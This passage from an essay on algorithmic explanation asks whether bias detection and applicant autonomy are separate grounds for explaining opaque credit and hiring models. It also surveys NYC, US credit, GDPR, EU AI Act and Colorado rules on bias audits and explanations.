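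Another of Buijsman's examples is a system that suggests which tests to run on a patient who may have sepsis, but doesn't make the diagnosis. The doctor can explain the diagnosis entirely from the test results. That explanation is probably enough for the patient, but if the system suggested fewer tests for women, the doctors' explanations would not reveal it.

Buijsman also considers telling people about a system as a whole, including its purpose, its known biases and how well humans supervise it. This could help someone object to the system in general, but not challenge a mistake in their own case.

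### Whether anyone can certify fairness without an explanation

Four links between the arguments might undermine their independence. One is that establishing whether a model is fair may require some kind of explanation. For example, comparing approval rates couldn't distinguish the two credit models that made identical decisions, although only one used gender.

Vaassen grants that developers need some insight into a model to make it fair, and adds that assessing its fairness might require opening the black box. But Vaassen treats this as a separate issue from the effect of opacity on autonomy.

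The two arguments are still logically independent despite the concession, since a model can be fair even if nobody can prove it. Vaassen uses a fair model to show that the complaint about planning would remain if the bias disappeared, but applicants who face a biased and opaque model can't plan either.

The link makes the two arguments harder to separate in practice. If certifying a model as fair requires an explanation, every certified model is transparent to at least one person. That person may be an auditor who has promised to keep the details secret, so applicants could still be told nothing. But someone would already have done much of the work of explaining the model, and a bank could no longer claim that telling applicants the main factors was technically impossible.

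### Applicants who find the bias themselves

Explanations intended for planning may also help to expose bias. Suppose the bank has to tell every refused applicant which factors counted against them. An auditor from another city might see nothing odd about a postcode being one of them, but an applicant who lives there may know that most of their neighbours belong to an ethnic minority. If several neighbours compare their letters and find that every one lists the postcode as a factor, they have grounds for suspicion that the auditor lacked.

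How often this happens depends on what the letters contain. A letter that only advised the applicant earning £30,000 to earn £35,800 would not mention the postcode, even though an unmarked postcode would also have changed the decision. Selbst and Barocas note that Wachter and colleagues, who proposed such explanations, concede that people who want to contest a decision will probably need to understand the logic behind it.

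Such advice may even make bias harder to notice. Selbst and Barocas worry that it treats the rules as given and shifts responsibility for bad outcomes from the designers to the people affected. If a bank tells an applicant to earn more, the applicant may blame themselves for the refusal and never ask whether the rule was fair.

Individual applicants also see very few decisions, so they are unlikely to notice a slight bias that shows only across thousands of them.

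This link gives people who accept the autonomy case a practical reason to favour letters that list all the main factors, including those applicants can't change, since such letters could serve both purposes. It doesn't affect whether the two arguments are logically independent.

### The same facts about inputs and outputs

Both arguments depend on knowing how changes in a model's inputs affect its outputs. An examiner changes a postcode to see whether a bank's model discriminates by area. An applicant wants to know what the model's output would be if they had no missed payments. These are the same kind of causal question, and the bank could answer both by rerunning the model with the changed input.

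The two arguments sometimes call for the same kind of tool. Vaassen's "glass box" for recording inputs and outputs comes from a proposal by Tubella and colleagues for detecting outputs that break moral norms. Vaassen suggests using a simpler version to inform applicants, because reporting correlations takes less work than checking them against norms. Standard statistical methods could then help distinguish causes from correlations.

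The shared facts still have different uses. Selbst and Barocas discuss a study which found that employees stayed longer in their jobs if they had installed a web browser that didn't come with their computer. If an employer's model used browser choice, an applicant who knew this could install another browser before applying. An examiner would learn much less from the same fact, because it is hard to tell whether browser choice reflects initiative, is a proxy for membership of a protected group or is linked to staying longer only by coincidence.

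Because the two arguments rely on the same facts, they can fail together. Babic and Cohen argue that current methods of explanation often can't guide people's actions and plans, reveal the actual reasons for a decision or support moral and legal judgements about it. If so, explanations will often disappoint both applicants and examiners. In reply to a similar worry, Vaassen argues that every explanation leaves out details, and that whether a method reliably gives the right explanation is an empirical question to investigate case by case. Experiments with LIME suggest that the answer does vary, since LIME's results can depend on how it switches off parts of the input.

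The two arguments are only partly independent. Either can hold even if a premise that only the other needs is false, such as the premise that outcome tests miss important biases or that people need to plan for a decision. But if nobody could produce accurate explanations of existing models, neither argument would be a good reason to demand them. Both might then become reasons to avoid opaque models for important decisions.

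Because the two arguments are linked, explaining a model is hard to separate into two tasks in practice. A bank that builds software to rerun its model for auditors can offer much the same service to applicants at little extra cost.

### Discrimination as a loss of freedom

The remaining link is that the detection case can be about freedom, as the autonomy case is, and not only about equality. Moreau argues in *The Relevance of Deliberative Freedom*, a chapter of her book *Faces of Inequality*, that discrimination is sometimes wrong because it takes away a kind of freedom.

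Moreau defines deliberative freedom as the freedom to think about one's life and act on one's conclusions without being disadvantaged by traits such as race or sex, or by what other people assume about those traits. It also includes not having to keep those traits constantly in mind. One of her examples is a gay couple in Colorado whose local baker refused to make them a wedding cake. Another shop gave them one for free, but they still felt that the baker had wronged them. Moreau suggests that the refusal forced them to think about their sexuality, and other people's views of it, while they were trying to plan a wedding.

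People don't have a right to be free of every such burden. Moreau thinks they have a right to a particular deliberative freedom when denying it would fail to respect them as equally capable of autonomy, by which she means deciding what matters to them and living accordingly. This depends partly on whether the burden reflects a person's own choices or other people's assumptions about who they are, and partly on the interests of everyone else affected. By this standard, a borrower can usually be expected to bear the cost of missed payments, but one who pays more because of assumptions about an ethnic group has a much stronger complaint.

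If Moreau is right, autonomy is part of the reason to look for bias, so the two arguments for explanation partly rest on the same value. However, Hellman (2020), in *Moreau’s Pluralism about Discrimination*, stresses that Moreau's theory also recognises other wrongs. Discrimination may unfairly subordinate people, placing them below others in society, and it may deny them access to basic goods. The detection case could rely on these wrongs even if autonomy had no value. It also covers faults that aren't discriminatory, such as one model's underestimate of the danger of pneumonia for patients with asthma, which is worth finding simply because it could kill someone.

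Sangiovanni (2024), in *Discrimination, Pluralism, and Social Subordination*, denies that deliberative freedom is a separate ground for objecting to discrimination. Sangiovanni imagines an orchestra that excludes women and non-white musicians because audiences prefer white men. The excluded musicians don't know the reason, so awareness of their race or sex has no effect on their decisions. The exclusion is still wrong, and Sangiovanni argues that this is because it supports the subordination of these groups.

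The objection is important here because hidden bias in an opaque model is very similar to this case. Moreau's chapter contains a possible reply. She argues that deliberative freedom requires real opportunities as well as freedom of thought, so people who only think they are free don't have it. Her example is someone considering whether to live in a neighbourhood where every bank refuses mortgages to people of their ethnicity. The musicians are in the same position, since they are planning careers that the orchestra has already closed to them.

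The reply seems to show that secret discrimination can reduce people's freedom. It doesn't show that loss of freedom is the main thing wrong with excluding the musicians, and Sangiovanni's explanation still fits the case at least as well. Moreau's theory can allow for this, because it doesn't require every wrongful exclusion to be wrong for the same reason.

Moreau and Vaassen also describe different losses. Vaassen is concerned with people who don't know how to influence a decision, and Moreau with people for whom a trait such as race has become a burden. A bank that publicly refuses everyone born abroad causes the loss Moreau describes, even though everyone knows its rule. GOV-1 leaves people not knowing how to influence a decision, but it doesn't make anyone's race or sex a burden.

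Telling people that a trait they can't change counted against them may even add to their burden. Moreau discusses "fixed costs", which people bear whatever they choose. Female professional athletes, for example, generally earn less than similarly skilled men whatever their sport, so their sex remains an issue even though they can't avoid the cost by choosing another sport. An applicant who learns that their ethnicity counted against them may think about it every time they apply for credit. On Moreau's view, keeping the rule secret wouldn't make them free, so the remedy would be to abolish it.

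The two arguments are therefore still logically independent, but this link weakens the claim that they rest on different values. Someone who thinks autonomy doesn't matter would have to reject Vaassen's argument completely, but would lose only one of several reasons for caring about bias. The link also gives defenders of autonomy a reason to support tests for bias, even when applicants learn nothing from them.

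### If outcome tests are enough to find bias

In Buijsman's summary, Krishnan holds that figures on how a model's outcomes are distributed are enough to identify bias, and that developers can then reduce it without making the model explainable. This is probably too optimistic, because an examiner may not know which groups to compare or what caused a difference. If Krishnan were right, though, the detection case would give almost no support to a demand for explanations, while the autonomy case would be just as strong. Buijsman writes that people's ability to steer outcomes themselves matters "even if the outcomes were exactly the same".

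The demand for explanations would become narrower, however. A model that finds tumours in scans or ranks emergency patients would need good outcome tests, but patients would have much less need for an explanation to help them plan. People applying for loans, jobs and university places would still need a reliable account of the main factors they could change, but hardly anyone would need every parameter explained.

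There is also another argument, besides the detection case, that explanations lead to better outcomes. Buijsman argues that an accurate model may not produce accurate decisions, because people often use its advice badly. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, with advice from an AI that was 86% accurate. They were right 53.9% of the time, slightly less often than participants without advice, who were right 55.5% of the time. This was largely because they kept their own answer in 72% of the cases where they disagreed with the AI. Too much trust can also be harmful. In a study of 181 recruiters, those with a more accurate AI made worse choices than those with a less accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort.

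Explanations might help people judge when to follow such advice, but the evidence for this is limited. Buijsman acknowledges that the usual lists of factors have made little or no difference in most experiments, although a few explanations designed for a particular task reduced excessive trust. Buijsman also accepts that if an opaque model leads to better results despite these problems, there is no outcome-based argument for replacing it with a less accurate but explainable one.

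In that situation, the autonomy argument alone would have to justify any loss of accuracy, which would be easier for some models than for others. Lara allows for exceptions, and a large gain in accuracy would be a natural reason for one. A lender might argue that secrecy lets it offer cheaper loans to everyone because applicants can't game the rules. Critics can now answer that secrecy may also be hiding discrimination. If outcome tests had ruled out discrimination, critics would have to show that being able to plan for a loan is worth paying slightly more for it.

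## What existing laws require: bias tests, explanations to affected people, or both

Lawmakers have usually written separate rules for finding bias and for informing affected people. New York City requires employers to publish the results of bias tests on their hiring tools, while US credit law requires lenders to tell applicants why they were refused credit. The European Union requires some of both through its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its AI Act.

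| Duty | Who gets the information | Mainly useful for | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City bias audit | The public | Finding bias | In force, weakly enforced |
| US reasons for refusing credit | The refused applicant | Correcting errors and planning | In force |
| GDPR right of access | The person who asks | Contesting a decision | In force |
| AI Act, Article 10 | The developer, and regulators | Finding bias | Applies from December 2027 at the earliest |
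| AI Act, Article 86 | The affected person who asks | Contesting a decision | Formally in force, but hard to use |
| Colorado's new AI law | The affected person | Contesting a decision | Due to start in January 2027 |

### A published ratio for hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) prescribes the calculation. For a tool that selects candidates,

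impact ratio = selection rate of a category / selection rate of the most selected category

The auditor calculates this ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, such as Hispanic women. The employer publishes the results on its website. The calculation resembles the one behind the four-fifths rule, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer that published a ratio of 0.5 would have complied with the law, though it might face a discrimination claim under another one.

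For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each category that scores above the median. This can hide a bias among the top scorers. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and 500 of each score above the median, so both rates are 50% and their ratio is 1. The employer interviews only the top 200, of whom 150 are men and 50 are women. Women then get interviews at a third of the men's rate, although the published audit shows no difference. The audit also leaves out age and disability.

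Candidates learn much less than an auditor does. The employer has to tell them in advance that it will use a tool and what characteristics the tool assesses. *New York City Adopts Final Regulations* reports that the employer must also tell them they may ask for an accommodation or a different selection process. It doesn't have to tell them why they were rejected. Candidates could therefore be as unable to plan as the students who apply to GOV-1, even if the tool has a perfect ratio.

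Few employers seem to have published anything. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues reported that of 391 employers they checked, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. The others may still have complied, because the law covers only tools that replace human judgement or weigh heavily in it, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools do.

Enforcement has been poor as well. The New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Among 32 companies, the city's agency had found one possible violation and the comptroller's staff found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The comptroller also criticised how the agency handled complaints. Even with better handling, complaints would probably expose few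 violations, since candidates may not know that a tool screened them.

### Reasons for a refused loan

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to the specific reasons why a lender refused them credit. Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the Act, requires lenders to give the principal reasons. A lender can't just cite its internal policies or tell applicants that their score was too low. Under the official commentary, the reasons must be factors the lender actually used, even if their connection with creditworthiness is unclear. Gillian Hadfield would allow any legitimate reason that fits the facts, but under the commentary a lender can't give a reason it didn't use.

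The rule doesn't require a lender to describe how or why a factor counted, and the commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. The bank with the 800 trees could truthfully tell the applicant on £30,000 that the main reasons were place of residence, payment history and income. But the applicant wouldn't learn that an unmarked postcode would have been enough for approval, and that a clean payment record would not have been.

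The letter might still help someone find a bias, since the bank can't leave out the postcode. But a lender could send an accurate letter to everyone it refuses and still refuse one ethnic group far more often than others. The lender may be unable to measure the difference because, outside mortgage lending, Regulation B generally forbids lenders from asking about race or sex. It makes an exception for lenders that want to test their own practices.

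### The retreat from disparate impact

Until 2026, Regulation B also referred to an "effects test", under which a lending practice could be illegal because of its unequal results even if nobody intended them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, has removed that reference. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reports that the bureau will no longer use disparate impact, including statistical analysis of lending patterns, to enforce the Act.

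The change took effect on July 21, 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* warns that courts may disagree with the bureau's reading of the Act. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* objects that the new reading contradicts 50 years of consistent authority. It also links the rule to Executive Order 14281 of April 2025, which directs federal agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement.

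An executive order can't repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into federal employment law in 1991, so rejected job applicants can still sue on that basis, even if federal agencies don't help them. For loans, whether people can sue on that basis depends on how courts interpret the Act.

None of the changes that Greenberg Traurig lists affects the duty to give reasons, so a US lender must still explain each refusal. But its federal regulator no longer objects to unequal refusal rates alone. This weakens the usual way of exposing discrimination in court, which starts with such statistics.

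### A phone contract for €10 a month

EU law gives people a broader right to information about automated decisions. The main judgment on this right is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

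The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. Lawyers long disagreed over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the phrase "to obtain an explanation" comes from a recital, part of the regulation's preamble. The EU's Court of Justice decided that people do have "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the process works and the result in their own case.

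The company must explain in plain language the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. A complex formula or a description of every step doesn't satisfy this duty, and the company can't refuse to explain because the model is too complicated. The Court suggested that for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. The counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed could therefore play a large part in meeting the duty.

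According to the Court, the main purpose of the right is to let people challenge a decision and give their view of it. This is closer to the accountability Vredenburgh wants than to planning, though an applicant who learns that a higher income would have changed the result can use that for both. The right can also give people limited help in finding bias. If the bank with the 800 trees were in the EU, it would have to tell applicants that it had used their postcodes, and neighbours could compare their letters. But it wouldn't have to tell them how its refusal rates differed between ethnic groups.

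An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted CK to receive more information, including the formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The other scores were meant to help her check whether the agency's account was accurate. If they had come with information about sex or age, they could also have served as a rough outcome test.

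The Court didn't give CK a right to see them. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal other people's data or a trade secret, it must show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A regulator or judge might therefore see evidence of bias that the affected person can't see.

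The judgment may also influence other rules on lending. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues that the GDPR is an important guide to the explanations lenders owe under the EU's Consumer Credit Directive because their wording is similar, but notes that not everyone agrees. The GDPR may also change. Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in July that disagreements had delayed a vote on proposed amendments, which still had to go through the EU's legislative process.

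### Checking the data under the AI Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to look for bias in "high-risk" systems, which include tools for hiring people and assessing their creditworthiness. Under Article 10, providers must examine their training and test data for biases that are likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. They must also consider their assumptions about what the data measure, a requirement that might have drawn attention to the health-care algorithm's use of cost as a stand-in for medical need.

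Article 10 doesn't prescribe a ratio like New York's or require providers to publish their findings. Regulators can ask for the documentation, and public bodies that enforce discrimination law can obtain it through those regulators. A provider could meet all these requirements without a refused applicant learning anything.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed providers' duties for hiring and credit systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A provider that launches a loan model in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design might never have to check its data under Article 10.

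The same amendment made it easier to look for bias voluntarily. A new Article 4a, which already applies, allows companies to use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, if other data would not be good enough. They must restrict access to these data and delete them once they have corrected the bias. Doshi-Velez and colleagues wanted a very similar arrangement.

The permission also covers systems that aren't high-risk and "deployers", the Act's term for organisations that use AI systems. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* points out that this extension doesn't oblige anyone to look for bias. Companies also have to keep the sensitive data from other parties, which may make it hard to hire the kind of independent auditor New York requires.

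### A right to explanation that may have to wait

Vaassen criticised the AI Act in 2022, when it was still a draft. The European Commission's 2021 proposal required providers to make high-risk systems transparent to "users", meaning organisations such as banks and employers. It gave people no right to an explanation of the decisions those organisations made about them. The final Act kept the duty to inform organisations and added a right to an explanation for affected people in Article 86.

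artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* sets out the final wording. If a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, a person who believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for an explanation. The deployer must explain the part the system played in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". Unlike the GDPR right, this one also covers decisions that a person makes with the help of AI. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

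Article 86 only partly satisfies the autonomy case, because the explanation comes after the decision. It also does little to reveal bias across many cases. The language model in Karvonen and Marks's study produced neutral-sounding reasons for rejecting Todd Baker but accepted the same CV under another name. An employer could pass on such reasons in good faith, and neither the employer nor the candidate would learn that the name had changed the result.

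It is unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 yet. It was not postponed, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The exemption for older systems also seems broad enough to cover the banks and employers that use them. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped make a decision about them is postponed too, so many wouldn't know to ask for an explanation.

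### Colorado's change of direction

In 2024, Colorado passed a law that would have required companies both to take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to inform the people affected, but the state replaced it before it took effect. The replacement, SB 26-189, which the governor signed on May 14, 2026, drops the duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

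The remaining duties mostly benefit affected people. Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law* lists advance notice, a plain-language explanation, a right to correct data and meaningful human review. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it. A bank could follow the new law and tell every refused applicant about the postcode without ever comparing its approval rates between ethnic groups. However, it would have to keep records for three years, which might help someone else make the comparison.

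An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in effect since January 2026, requires employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and forbids them to use it in a discriminatory way (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). It specifically bans using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. But the amendment doesn't require a bias audit, so an employer could break the ban without knowing it.
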